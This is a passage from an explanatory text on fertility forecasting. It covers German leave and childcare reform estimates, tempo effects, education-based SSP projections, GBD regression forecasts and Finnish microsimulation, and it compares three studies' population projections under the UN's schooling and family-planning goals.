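Better estimates of a policy's effect come from reforms that treated some people differently from others. In one such reform, in 2007, Germany replaced a means-tested payment for new parents with the *Elterngeld*, a benefit linked to previous earnings. According to *Parental leave benefit and differential fertility responses* (Cygan-Rehm, 2016), the government wanted to make it easier to start a family, shorten mothers' breaks from work and involve fathers more.

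Germany's 2007 parental leave reform was worth up to €21,000 to women with high earnings and much less to others. Raute (2018), in *Can financial incentives reduce the baby gap?*, compared how births changed in the two groups for up to five years afterwards. Fertility rose by up to 23% among highly educated women relative to less educated ones.

This figure can't go straight into a national scenario because it covers only highly educated women. If they had a fifth of all births, a 23% rise among them would add 4.6% to the total, or about 0.06 to a TFR of 1.40. Even that is too high if the reform left some less educated women with less money and they had fewer children as a result, because the comparison between the two groups counts the fall in their births as part of the gain.

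Bujard and Passet (2013) studied the same reform with census survey data and individual birth histories. They found the clearest effect among highly educated women aged 35 to 44, who seem to have been catching up on postponed births.

The evidence that childcare raises fertility is somewhat stronger. From the mid-2000s, western Germany greatly expanded public childcare for children under three, and some districts opened places much faster than others. Bauernschuster and Hener used these differences and birth register data to estimate that a ten-percentage-point increase in coverage raised births by about 2.8%. A thirty-point increase would add about 0.12 children per woman. Most of the increase in births came from mothers having more children rather than from fewer women remaining childless.

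Changes in ordinary child benefit reveal less about its effect on fertility, since governments usually change it for all families at once and leave no comparison group. The effect is often easier to study with a model of how families make decisions. Wang (2026), in *Fertility and Family Leave Policies in Germany*, built a life-cycle model in which women decide about work and children, and taxes, leave benefits and childcare affect the cost of each choice. Because the model simulates whole lives, it can estimate completed fertility, which a five-year comparison cannot. In the model, Germany's leave and childcare reforms both raised completed fertility.

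Wang also searched for the best combination of policies. RFBerlin's summary, *How Germany Could Raise Its Low Birth Rate*, puts the resulting rise in the birth rate at 5.7% if Germany also taxed spouses individually. The rise would be only 0.8% if Germany kept joint taxation, which pools a couple's income and so taxes the second earner at a high rate. The effect of a benefit therefore depends on the rest of the tax and benefit system, and an estimate from one country may not hold in another.

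The last column of the table converts the estimates into births per woman for a country with a TFR of 1.40.

| Policy | Design | Estimated effect | Change from 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-linked leave benefit | Comparison of groups, up to five years | Up to 23% for highly educated women, relative to others | About 0.06, if they have a fifth of births |
| Childcare coverage up by 10 points | Comparison of districts | 2.8% | 0.04 |
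| Childcare coverage up by 30 points | Same estimate, scaled up | About 8.4% | 0.12 |
| Best policy mix, joint taxation | Life-cycle model | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| Best policy mix, individual taxation | Life-cycle model | 5.7% | 0.08 |

### Births added and births brought forward

A policy that raises the TFR by 0.12 may lead women to have more children or to have the same number of children sooner. In the first few years, the TFR can be the same in both cases.

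If a country whose TFR would otherwise stay at 1.40 raises childcare coverage by 30 points between 2027 and 2031, or six points a year, the German estimate implies that its TFR rises by 0.024 each year and reaches 1.52 in 2031. If these are additional births, the TFR stays at that level as long as the places stay open.

Now suppose that couples have their children earlier but do not have more of them. The timing formula used earlier, TFR = (1 − r) × TFR*, which the demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed in 1998, gives the change in the mean age at childbearing that would produce the same rise. With TFR* at 1.40, the TFR reaches 1.52 only in a year when the mean age falls by 0.086 years. Over the five years, the mean age has to fall by about 0.26 years, or three months. Once it stops falling, the TFR returns to 1.40, even though parents remain younger than before. If couples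 later go back to their old timing, for example because the government closes the new places, the TFR stays below 1.40 until the mean age has risen by three months again. The last column of the table assumes that this return takes five years.

| Year | More births | Earlier births, new timing lasts | Earlier births, old timing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2027 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
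| 2029 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 2031 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 2032–2036 | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 2037 onwards | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The sudden drop in 2032 comes from the formula, and real couples would adjust more gradually. The formula also leaves out changes in how births are spread over women's lives. These changes can distort the TFR too, as Mazzuco and Zanotto emphasise in *Tempo effects in period TFR*.

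If the country has 400,000 women at each age, 0.12 births per woman means 48,000 extra births a year. Planners would need to provide for 480,000 extra children born in the ten years after 2031 if the policy adds births, but none if it only changes their timing.

A scenario can also treat the effect as a mix of additional births and earlier births. If additional births make up a share s of the effect, the TFR eventually settles at 1.40 + 0.12 × s, or 1.46 when s is one half. Bauernschuster and Hener found no sign that earlier births drove their result, which supports a high s. But they could not follow the younger women to the end of their childbearing years, so a careful forecaster would still include values of s below 1.

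The mothers' ages help distinguish additional births from births that were only moved earlier. A policy that only changes timing should lower the mean age at childbearing, and birth rates at older ages should fall a few years later. The births that Bujard and Passet found among women over 35 are more likely to be additional, because a woman of 40 has little time left to have the child later without the policy. For a temporary bonus, s is probably low, and the Lucas critique applies to any forecast that uses such an estimate for a permanent benefit.

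### How much to expect from family policy

Those who expect family policy to have a lasting effect on fertility mainly cite evidence such as that from German childcare, where the increase does not seem to come from parents simply having children earlier, and Wang's simulations of completed fertility. They also argue that most studies stop too early. *Family Policy and Demographic Effects* argues that German reforms affect fertility only after long delays, because new childcare places and parental leave coexisted with half-day schools and a tax system designed for male breadwinners. Couples may not trust the new childcare and leave until they have seen other parents use them for several years. On this view, a flat TFR soon after a reform is weak evidence that the reform failed.

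The argument is plausible but hard to test. A longer delay leaves more time for other things to change, and supporters can always say that the effect needs a few more years to appear.

Sceptics of family policy point to the Nordic countries, which demographers used to cite as proof that generous leave, childcare and equality between parents keep fertility high. Births there fell substantially in the 2010s, and Finland's TFR reached 1.35 in 2019. The decline shows that such policies are not enough to keep fertility high, but they may still have had an effect. Fertility might have fallen further without them, and Berrington and colleagues cite research that links part of the Nordic decline to welfare cuts after the recession.

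The sceptics' better argument is that the estimated effects are small. Wang's best policy mix adds 0.08 to a TFR of 1.40 with a major tax reform and 0.01 without one. A 30-point expansion of childcare adds 0.12, but a country that already has places for most young children cannot repeat it. Either gain would leave a TFR of 1.40 more than half a child per woman below replacement level. Ordinary swings in fertility can also easily hide effects of this size, since Germany's TFR fell by more than 0.2 between 2016 and 2024.

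Ciganda and colleagues forecast continued fertility decline in much of the world, but their forecast has limited relevance to this dispute. It reflects what usually happened in countries at a similar level of fertility, with whatever family policies they had, so it can't predict the effect of a much larger programme than any of those countries tried.

German women who were 30 when the leave reform began in 2007 are now 49, so almost all of them have finished having children. Their completed fertility can show whether they had more children on average or only changed when they had them. But because the reform applied to the whole country, researchers would still need to compare women who gained a lot from it with women who gained little to estimate its effect.

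## How structural projections build in education, health and policy

The scenarios so far use covariates to adjust a forecast that could be made without them. A structural projection instead calculates fertility from schooling, contraception or partnership. A planner can then change one step of the calculation and trace the effect on births. But whoever makes the projection has to choose a separate assumption about the future for each step.

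### Schooling groups with their own birth rates

The Wittgenstein Centre, whose method Liu used to project schooling, divides the women of each country by age and by six levels of schooling, from none to post-secondary. Each level has its own birth rates, so the national birth rate at age a is a weighted average:

f(a, t) = Σ s(e, a, t) × f(e, a, t)

The sum runs over schooling levels e, and s is the share of women aged a at that level.

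A made-up country has only two groups of women, those who finished lower secondary school and those who did not, in the same proportions at every age.

| | Share who finished | TFR, did not finish | TFR, finished | National TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 6.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| More schooling, same birth rates | 60% | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Same schooling, birth rates 20% lower | 40% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
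| Both changes | 60% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

In the second row, birth rates within each group stay the same, but the national TFR falls by 0.5. This equals the 0.20 rise in the share who finished times the 2.5 gap in TFR between the groups. In a real country, this fall would take about thirty years because the extra schooling reaches the youngest women first.

This calculation treats the whole gap between the groups as an effect of schooling. If some of the gap comes from family wealth, the projected fall is too large. Another error may make it too small. Adhikari, Lutz and Kebede (2024), in *Forecasting Africa's fertility decline by female education groups*, used survey data on about a million cases in sub-Saharan Africa and found that where more women had been to school, fertility was lower in every schooling group. If women without schooling adopt the smaller families they see around them,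 a change in the mix will lower fertility by more than 0.5. But places with more schools also tend to be richer, so this comparison has a confounding problem too.

*Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* (KC, Dhakad and colleagues, 2024) models education with five progression ratios, each of which is the share of people at one level who go on to the next. If 90% of girls start primary school, 90% of those finish it, and 80% of those complete lower secondary, then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, complete at least lower secondary. The model assumes that everyone who finishes lower secondary school does so by ages 20–24, and that nobody gains a level after ages 30–34. The expected path for each ratio follows the average past trend across all countries.

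### Experts set the overall level

KC and colleagues start with a path for the national TFR rather than forecasting each group's birth rates from that group's own past. For 2050 they use values that experts chose for earlier editions. After that, the TFR moves slowly towards 1.75, which it reaches in 2200, so a country that has dropped to 1.6 or below before 2100 recovers while the others keep declining.

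They then look for birth rates for each education group that reproduce this national path, given the expected mix of schooling and a set of ratios between the groups' rates. The ratios initially come from surveys. Once the TFR is down to 1.8, they converge to fixed values relative to women with post-secondary education: 1.42 for women with primary schooling or less, 1.35 for lower secondary and 1.14 for upper secondary.

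Suppose the experts' TFR for some future year is 3.0, 70% of women will have finished school, and those who have not finished have 1.5 times as many births. If x is the TFR of women who finished,

x × (0.7 + 0.3 × 1.5) = 3.0

so x is 2.61, and the other group's TFR is 3.91. If a new policy raises the share who finish to 90%, the national TFR becomes 2.61 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5) = 2.74. Only the departure from the expected mix changes the forecast, so this method avoids counting the usual rise in schooling twice. It also means that schooling has no influence on the reference forecast of 3.0, except through whatever the experts had in mind.

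### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Climate researchers use these projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five scenarios for how societies might develop this century. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where the work began, the updated population figures were released in 2025. The high- and low-fertility versions apply a percentage change to the birth rates of every schooling group. The table gives the size of the change from 2060 onwards.

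| Pathway | Schooling | Birth rates within each schooling group |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Midway between the expected trend and the UN goal | 25% below medium in high-fertility countries, 12.5% below in low-fertility ones |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Expected trend | Medium |
| SSP3, fragmentation | Progression ratios stay at 2020 levels | 25% above medium |
| SSP4, inequality | Ratios up to lower secondary 10% below 2020 levels; higher ones follow the trend | 25% above medium in high-fertility countries, 25% below in low-fertility ones |
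| SSP5, conventional development | As in SSP1 | As in SSP1 |

SSP1 and SSP2 differ in both schooling and the birth rates assumed for each education group, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of schooling alone. In the two-group example, the extra schooling and a 25% cut in each group's birth rates would together lower the national TFR from 5.0 to 3.4, but only 0.5 of that fall would come from the change in the education mix. A planner can estimate the effect of schooling alone by combining SSP1's schooling with SSP2's birth rates for each group.

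SSP1 stops halfway to the UN goal because KC and colleagues consider universal secondary schooling by 2030 unrealistic for countries that now have very little of it. Their projection for meeting the goal in full illustrates this, because the share of Niger's secondary-school graduates who continue their studies passes 80% around mid-century and soon exceeds Germany's.

### A fifth fewer births from family planning

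Abel, Barakat and colleagues (2016), in *Meeting the Sustainable Development Goals leads to lower world population growth*, used the same kind of model to estimate what would happen if governments met the UN's goals. They built three scenarios:

- SDG1 has universal upper secondary schooling by 2030 and birth rates 20% lower in every schooling group.
- SDG2 has the same cut in birth rates but only universal lower secondary schooling.
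- SDG3 has universal upper secondary schooling and a cut of 10%.

The cut, measured against SSP2, represents better access to family planning and grows gradually until 2030. Birth rates then gradually return to the SSP2 path, reaching it once the country's TFR has fallen to 1.6. The goals therefore give progress a one-time boost, whereas in SSP1 the faster progress continues all century.

The 20% figure comes from an analysis of surveys in 59 developing countries by Bradley and colleagues, who estimated that the average TFR would be 3.3 instead of 4.1 if every woman who wanted no more children used contraception. The estimated fall was 26% in East and Southern Africa (from 5.0 to 3.7) but only 9% in West and Central Africa (from 5.4 to 4.9), where women want larger families. For Nigeria, a 20% cut is therefore about twice the estimate for its region. It would lower the country's TFR of 4.8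 by nearly one birth per woman instead of 0.44, so SDG3 is the better guide there.

The 20% cut in fertility within every education group may also double-count part of the effect of schooling. Abel and colleagues argue that the effects of family planning and schooling are distinct, since family planning helps women have the number of children they want and schooling reduces that number. But women who have been to school also tend to use more contraception, so moving women into higher education groups already removes some of the unmet need for it.

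In the published version, Abel and colleagues project a world population of 8.2 to 8.7 billion in 2100, though this range also reflects lower death rates.

### Is expert judgement a weakness?

Vollset, Goren and colleagues (2020), forecasters at the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, point out in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* that the Wittgenstein projections have no uncertainty intervals. They also note that the projections assume fertility will return to a TFR of 1.75, so fertility in Taiwan, where the TFR was 1.04 in 2017, rises steadily all century.

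The experts' record so far is mixed. Fertility in 2015–2020 was higher than the 2013 edition had projected in most countries, including Chad and Uzbekistan, and lower in South Korea, Jamaica and several other places. KC and colleagues updated the starting values but kept most assumptions for 2050, so the projections now assume a faster decline by 2050 in countries where it has stalled.

Extrapolation has a weakness too. In 2016 Abel and colleagues criticised the UN's projections for depending so heavily on the latest data, which are often poor in the countries that matter most. They attribute a drop in Nigeria's median projected population for 2100, from 914 million to 752 million, to a small revision of the UN's estimate of the country's TFR for 2005–2010, from 6.00 to 5.91. A fixed value for 2050 limits such swings. It also lets forecasters allow for policies that no country has tried,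 though they may misjudge the effects.

Adhikari and colleagues reduce the reliance on judgement by estimating how fertility in each schooling group changes as schooling spreads. They use these estimates to make projections for 37 African countries. This improves projections of the decline from high fertility, but it does not show whether 1.75 is a sensible level for the decline to end at.

### Completed fertility in the GBD forecasts

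The GBD forecasters model completed cohort fertility because it is steadier than the TFR. Among country-years with fertility below replacement level, the TFR rose in 29.4% and completed fertility in only 13.9%. In the 2020 version,

completed fertility = β₀ + β₁ × met need + s(schooling) + η

where s is a smooth curve. Schooling is the average number of years that women of the cohort have by age 25. Met need is the share of women needing contraception who use a modern method, also at age 25. The term η is the part that neither covariate explains. It follows a random walk, so a country with unusually high fertility for its level of schooling keeps roughly that distance from the curve.

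According to Vollset and colleagues, schooling and met need for contraception together account for 80.5% of the variation in completed fertility across countries and over 48 years. This is weaker evidence of a relationship than it seems, because shared trends alone can make a regression on levels fit closely.

The 2024 version, in *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, averages three regressions, which use two, three and four covariates. The added covariates are under-5 mortality and population density in habitable areas. Liu and Raftery found that child mortality explained almost nothing once they accounted for the decline expected from past fertility. The GBD regressions don't include that expected decline, so mortality may be useful in them as a sign of how far the fertility transition has gone.

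The 2024 regressions predict a transformed version of completed fertility C:

ln[(C − 0.7) / (10 − C)]

This transformation keeps C between 0.7 and 10, and it means that the same change in schooling or contraception has less effect when fertility is low. A change that lowers the transformed value by 0.1 reduces completed fertility by 0.23 for a cohort with 5 children per woman, but by 0.07 for one with 1.5. The forecasters convert cohort fertility to calendar years by spreading each cohort's births over its reproductive ages, then adding up the rates for each year. Greater contraceptive use among women aged 25 in 2030 therefore affects the TFR until the 2050s.

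### The five GBD scenarios

In the schooling scenario, everyone has at least 12 years of education by age 25 from 2030 onwards. In the contraception scenario, met need rises in a straight line to 100% by 2030 and stays there. The table gives the resulting global TFRs.

| Scenario | 2050 | 2100 | 95% interval for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.25–1.96 |
| Schooling goal met | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.26–1.92 |
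| Contraception goal met | 1.64 | 1.52 | 1.21–1.87 |
| Pro-natal policies | 1.93 | 1.68 | 1.36–2.04 |
| All three combined | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.35–1.95 |

Meeting the schooling goal lowers the global TFR by 0.18 in 2050 but by only 0.03 in 2100, presumably because schooling is also widespread in the reference scenario by then.

For the pro-natal scenario, the forecasters assumed a policy effect rather than estimating it within the model. In this scenario, a country introduces childcare subsidies, longer parental leave and similar support once its TFR drops below 1.75. Its TFR then rises by 0.2 over five years, and the gain lasts for the rest of the century. Georgia's TFR in the reference scenario, for example, is 1.80 in 2050, so the policies add nothing then, but by 2100 it is 1.52 and the policies raise it to 1.72. The global gain in 2100 is smaller, at 0.09, because many women live in countries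 such as Nigeria, where the reference TFR is still above 1.75.

The forecasters took the 0.2 from wider research and from past rises in the TFR that coincided with such policies, although those rises may have had other causes. The rebounds recorded in the study are another reason to doubt the 0.2. Among the 47 countries and territories where the TFR had rebounded from a low point, it was an average of 0.20 higher by 2021. Completed fertility had rebounded from below replacement level in only 15, by an average of 0.02. A lasting rise of 0.2 in the TFR would eventually raise completed fertility by 0.2, ten times the average rebound so far. That is also more than the 0.12 that the German estimates imply for a 30-point expansion of childcare.

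In 2100, the TFR in the combined scenario is 0.03 above the reference, although the differences from the three separate scenarios sum to −0.01. One reason is that more schooling and contraception bring countries below the 1.75 threshold sooner, and the pro-natal rule then adds 0.2 to each country's TFR. A scenario without that rule is therefore a better guide to the effects of schooling and contraception.

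### Wanting contraception and having access to it

Leontine Alkema, a statistician who helped to develop BayesTFR, has criticised the choice of met need as a predictor. Alkema, in *The Global Burden of Disease fertility forecasts*, also argues that the forecasts depend on unvalidated assumptions. The trouble with met need is that it mixes how many women want contraception with how many can get it. These two invented countries have the same value:

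| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Women who need contraception | 20% | 80% |
| Women who use a modern method | 10% | 40% |
| Met need | 50% | 50% |
| Users if met need reaches 100% | 20% | 80% |

Country B has four times as many contraceptive users as country A and would gain four times as many from universal access, but the regression treats the two countries alike. Like unmet need, met need can also move in the wrong direction when contraceptive use rises. If the share of women who need contraception in country A doubles to 40% while use rises to 15%, met need falls to 37.5%, even though more women are avoiding births.

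The problem seems to extend to low fertility, since meeting the contraception goal lowers Albania's forecast TFR in 2050 from 1.34 to 0.86. Many Albanian couples have long relied on withdrawal, which does not count towards met need, and have evidently still had small families. Modern methods would prevent some unplanned births, but are unlikely to prevent the third of all births that the forecast implies.

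Vollset and colleagues report that their model forecast withheld data with smaller errors than the statistical models the UN uses. This is good evidence for their reference forecast but weak evidence for their contraception scenario, since met need could predict fertility well simply because it rises when women want fewer children. Like Liu's contraception scenarios, theirs is easier to defend as showing what happens when demand and access grow together.

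### Disputes over data and low fertility

The demographers Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomáš Sobotka objected to the data in the 2020 forecasts and to the assumptions about low fertility. The Conversation's *Is global fertility really plummeting* describes similar concerns among a group of demographers, who thought the models, data and assumptions needed more scrutiny and were preparing a letter for *The Lancet*, which had published the forecasts.

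The 2024 edition has somewhat better data, adding 147 surveys, 21 censuses and 634 country-years of birth registration. More data cannot settle the argument about low fertility, though, because so few countries have had it for long.

That argument matters because Vollset and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the gap between their world population forecast and the UN's to lower fertility in countries below replacement level, above all China and India. They defend their forecast by pointing to the selection problem in BayesTFR, which leaves places such as Thailand and Greece out of its estimate of recovery. Rebounds in completed fertility are also rare, which supports their position.

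But doubts about recovery are not evidence that more schooling and contraception will keep pushing fertility down. The lowest TFRs in the 2024 forecasts for 2100 are 0.69 in Bhutan and 0.77 in the Maldives, both below South Korea's 0.82. These figures extrapolate a relationship from the fertility transition far beyond it. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain mentions the earlier criticism but thinks the 2024 study illustrates the expected trends well. The general direction of the forecasts is much less controversial than the exact levels.

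### Simulating one life at a time

The third design starts with individual women. Ciganda and Todd (2019), in *The Limits to Fertility Recuperation*, built a simulation in which each woman gets a level of education and a work status based on real data for her birth cohort. She then lives through a sequence of events:

1. She starts living with a partner, usually later if she spent longer in education.
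2. The couple settles on a desired number of children.
3. Each year they decide whether to try for a child. Education, work and the time since the last birth affect the decision.
4. If they try, her age determines the chance of conceiving. If they don't, there is still a risk of an unplanned pregnancy, which is lower for educated women and in years when better contraception is available.
5. After a birth there is a pause, and the yearly decisions resume until she is too old to conceive.

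In one example, a woman born in 1940 leaves school after the primary level and has a job. She moves in with a partner at 26. They want two children, although most couples at the time want three. She has her first child at 29. Contraception fails twice, and she has a second child at 33 and an unwanted third at 37. The TFR and completed fertility come from counting births across thousands of such lives.

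Ciganda, Hellstrand and Myrskylä (2023), in *Future Fertility Scenarios in Finland*, applied the simulation to Finland, where the TFR had fallen to 1.35 by 2019. (Daniel Ciganda also led the work on NeuralTFR.) Leaving out the effects of the recession, the average number of children that newly formed couples want is

The value is D × [1 − (1 − p) × δ] if the woman works and D × [1 + (1 − p) × δ] if she does not.

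D is the current average for all women, p is the share of women with the same work status as the woman in the couple, and δ is the largest possible proportional departure from the average. In an invented example, D is 2.5, δ is 0.2, and 40% of all women work, compared with 60% of women in new couples. New couples want 2.2 children if the woman works and 2.7 if she does not, or 2.4 on average. This is below 2.5, so D falls for later couples. Once young women are no more likely to work than older ones, the average for new couples equals D and the decline stops.

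Finland is now roughly at this point. Women's employment and modern contraception have levelled off, and so has higher education, at just under 60% of women. In the simulation, completed fertility therefore differs little whether education starts rising again or falls. But if education expands, women have their children later, which lowers the TFR.

Desired family size has a much larger effect. In the most likely scenario, it settles slightly above 1.9 and completed fertility ends up between 1.6 and 1.7. Completed fertility would be about 1.8 if couples went back to wanting 2.1 children, and about 1.1 if desired family size kept falling. Even in the favourable case, women have fewer children than they want, partly because those who start late have little time left. Ciganda and Todd similarly concluded that in France, Ireland and Spain, better conditions for parents can close the gap between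 wanted and actual children, but that this gap is already small.

The simulation has so many parameters that it might fit almost any data. To narrow the possible values, Ciganda, Hellstrand and Myrskylä choose those that best fit three kinds of data at once: birth rates by age since 1960, completed fertility by education, and survey answers about desired family size. They acknowledge that other models might fit as well. They also leave out separation and migration, and assume that couples never change their minds about how many children they want.

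Their forecast puts fertility higher than extrapolation does for women born after 1990. In it, the TFR returns to its pre-recession level within about a decade as women stop postponing births. Finland's TFR had fallen further by 2024, to about 1.25, though there is still time for women to have the births they delayed.

This design shows what would follow if couples wanted 2.1 children again, but not whether any benefit or childcare programme would make them want more. A ministry building a policy scenario would need an estimate of that effect from another source. The German reforms provide evidence on births, but not on how many children people want.

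## Comparing scenarios with structural projections

Three studies estimated how much smaller the population would be if governments met the UN's goals for schooling and family planning in 2030. For the same 72 countries in 2100, Liu estimated a reduction of 1.03 billion people, Abel and colleagues 0.76 billion, and Vollset and colleagues 1.88 billion. Before using one of these estimates, a planner has to find out how much of the difference between them comes from schooling and contraception.

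### A procedure for the comparison

Five things should match before anyone compares two projections:

1. The countries. Add up only those that every model covers.
2. The starting values. Check fertility and population in the first year that the projections share.
3. The horizon. Use the same calendar year and the same deadline for the goal.
4. The measure. The TFR is not completed fertility, and the median of many simulations is not the same thing as a single projected path.
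5. The meaning of the target. "Universal access" to contraception can mean several things.

The next step is to subtract each scenario from the reference scenario of its own model and compare these differences. Errors that affect both scenarios equally, such as a wrong starting population, mostly cancel. The reference levels are worth comparing only after this step.

Any remaining gap usually comes from differences in the inputs, the size of the policy effect or the assumption about low fertility. The timing of the gap helps identify its source. Different inputs show up in the first years of a projection, different effect sizes produce a gap between scenarios soon after the target date, and low-fertility assumptions matter mostly late in the century.

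### Matching the three models

Liu made scenarios for 83 countries, but Abel and colleagues have no projections for 11 of them, including Afghanistan, Angola, Sudan and Yemen, so the comparison covers 72. It is still fair because all three totals omit the same countries, but each total is smaller than it would be for all 83.

The measure was harder to match because Abel and colleagues give one path per country, while the other two models produce distributions. Vollset and colleagues did not publish their individual simulations, so nobody else can compute the median for the 72 countries together. Liu instead added up the country medians, but this sum can differ from the median of the combined population. Suppose two unrelated countries are each equally likely to have 100, 200 or 600 million people. Their medians add up to 400 million, but the median of their combined population is 700 million.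 In Liu's own projections, the sum of medians was close to the true median. The same may be true for Vollset and colleagues, but checking would require their simulations.

Liu's scenario with no unmet need most closely matches the goals in the other two models. For Abel and colleagues, the table uses SDG2, which has the same schooling target. One mismatch remains because Abel and colleagues also assume lower death rates when governments meet the goals, and the extra survivors hide part of the fall in births.

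The table gives populations in billions.

| | Liu, no unmet need | Liu, 75% of demand | Abel and colleagues | Vollset and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050, reference | 5.52 | 5.52 | 5.02 | 5.42 |
| 2050, goals met | 5.17 | 5.23 | 4.66 | 4.82 |
| Difference | 0.35 (6%) | 0.28 (5%) | 0.36 (7%) | 0.60 (11%) |
| 2100, reference | 7.01 | 7.01 | 5.41 | 5.61 |
| 2100, goals met | 5.98 | 6.17 | 4.66 | 3.73 |
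| Difference | 1.03 (15%) | 0.84 (12%) | 0.76 (14%) | 1.88 (34%) |

### Differences before levels

Comparing one study's scenario with another study's reference gives absurd results. Comparing Liu's 5.98 billion with Abel and colleagues' reference of 5.41 billion would make meeting the goals appear to add 570 million people. Comparing Vollset and colleagues' 3.73 billion with Liu's reference would make it appear to reduce the population by 3.28 billion, far more than in any of the models.

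For 2050, Liu gets almost the same within-model reduction as Abel and colleagues by a very different method, and Vollset and colleagues get a much larger one. By 2100, the first two reductions differ more in absolute terms, at 1.03 and 0.76 billion, but are still close as percentages, at 15% and 14%.

A short calculation shows where the gap comes from. Write R for a model's reference population and p for the share by which meeting the goals reduces it, so that the reduction is p × R. For two models,

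p₁R₁ − p₂R₂ = p₂ × (R₁ − R₂) + (p₁ − p₂) × R₁

The first term on the right is the part due to different reference populations, and the second is the part due to different effects.

| Gap in 2100, billions | From the reference level | From the effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu minus Abel and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Vollset and colleagues minus Abel and colleagues | 0.03 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

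About four-fifths of the gap between Liu's projection and that of Abel and colleagues therefore comes from the larger baseline population in Liu's model. The gap between Vollset and colleagues and Abel and colleagues comes almost entirely from different estimates of the policy effect. Swapping the order of the models changes each part by no more than 0.04 billion. The calculation assumes that a policy's effect grows in proportion to the population, which is only roughly true.

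Percentages also make Liu's milder contraception target easier to compare. Its reduction of 0.84 billion is close to Abel and colleagues' 0.76 billion, but it is a smaller percentage of a larger population.

### Why one effect is so much larger

In Vollset and colleagues' projections, the reduction grows from 11% in 2050 to 34% in 2100. If governments meet the goals, the population of the 72 countries falls by 23% between 2050 and 2100. The population stays level in Abel and colleagues' scenario and grows by 16% in Liu's.

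Differing assumptions about low fertility probably explain much of this. Liu's covariates have no effect once a country enters Phase III, and Abel and colleagues return birth rates to the reference path as fertility falls. In Vollset and colleagues' regression, by contrast, more schooling and more met need for contraception keep lowering completed fertility, however low it already is.

But their effect was already the largest in 2050, when many of these countries should still have had fairly high fertility, so the effect sizes must differ too. The weaker link between the covariates and fertility in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about half of the 72 countries, can't be the main reason, because only Liu allows for it and Abel and colleagues still get a result close to Liu's. Met need is a more likely reason, since it mixes demand for contraception with access to it. Rerunning Vollset and colleagues'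 model with the policy effects switched off below replacement level could separate the two explanations by showing how much of the 34% remains.

### Why the reference levels differ

The reference populations for 2100 differ by up to 1.60 billion. This exceeds every policy effect in the table except Vollset and colleagues' 1.88 billion, so a reader who compares only the population levels learns more about the choice of model than about the goals.

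Liu attributes the gap to differences in data and in assumptions about low fertility. Abel and colleagues used the Wittgenstein Centre's 2014 schooling data, while Liu used the 2018 update, which has a later baseline year and reconstructs past schooling differently. Vollset and colleagues used their own institute's estimates of past fertility, which tend to be lower than the UN's in sub-Saharan Africa. Liu also keeps BayesTFR's model of low fertility, under which the combined population of the 72 countries is still growing in 2100. In the other two reference projections, it peaks around mid-century or somewhat later.

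Liu's reference projection is already 0.49 billion people above Abel and colleagues' in 2050, so different inputs or a different pace of decline must account for much of the gap between them. It is only 0.10 billion above Vollset and colleagues' in 2050 but 1.40 billion above in 2100. This suggests, but does not prove, that low-fertility assumptions explain the gap, because a difference in fertility can take decades to show up in population totals. Comparing the TFR paths as well would show more clearly when fertility starts to differ.

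Reference projections also go out of date. Liu built on the UN's 2019 edition, which projected a world population of 10.9 billion by the end of the century, according to The New York Times' *World Population Could Peak Decades Ahead of U.N. Forecast, Study Asserts* (2020). The 2024 edition projects 10.2 billion. Five years of new data and revised methods changed the projected total by about as much as meeting both goals does in Abel and colleagues' model.

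### A baseline as a yardstick

A baseline built only from fertility histories can help show which published projections depart from past experience. Comparing the projections only with each other shows just that they differ. Ciganda and colleagues fitted NeuralTFR to data up to 2023 and compared its forecasts for 130 countries and territories with the UN's 2024 projections and the GBD reference scenario. They weighted the countries by their 2023 populations throughout, so that changes in the mean reflect fertility rather than faster population growth in some countries.

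| | Mean TFR, 2024 | Mean TFR, 2038 | Change | Below 1.5 in 2038 | Below 1.3 in 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTFR | 1.97 | 1.76 | −0.21 | 58 | 12 |
| UN | 1.98 | 1.81 | −0.17 | 42 | 11 |
| GBD | 1.93 | 1.66 | −0.27 | 57 | 24 |

In the data for 2023, the mean was 1.98, with 44 populations below 1.5 and 19 below 1.3.

Part of each gap in 2038 already exists in 2024. GBD is 0.04 below NeuralTFR in 2024 and 0.10 below it in 2038, so its faster decline after 2024 accounts for 0.06 of the final gap. The gap between the UN and GBD grows from 0.05 to 0.15 over the same period, and the gap between NeuralTFR and the UN grows from 0.01 to 0.05. GBD's projections begin in 2022, so its 2024 gaps with the other two may reflect two years of projected decline as well as different data.

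Counts of countries are harder to split in this way, because a forecaster would have to shift every country's path to a common TFR in 2024 and then count again. Counts can also exaggerate small differences. The spline regression has almost the same mean as NeuralTFR in 2038 (1.75), but it puts only 50 populations below 1.5. The ten populations that only one of the models puts below 1.5 have forecasts between 1.43 and 1.53 in both.

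The gap of 16 between NeuralTFR and the UN is more substantial. Of the 44 populations below 1.5 in 2023, nine are above it by 2038 in the UN's projections and none in NeuralTFR's. Of the 43 that started between 1.5 and 2.1, seven drop below 1.5 in the UN's projections and 14 in NeuralTFR's. The UN's projected recoveries from below 1.5 therefore account for nine of the 16, and its slower declines among populations that started above 1.5 account for the other seven. Starting values may also matter, because the UN's estimate for a country can differ from the reported rate.

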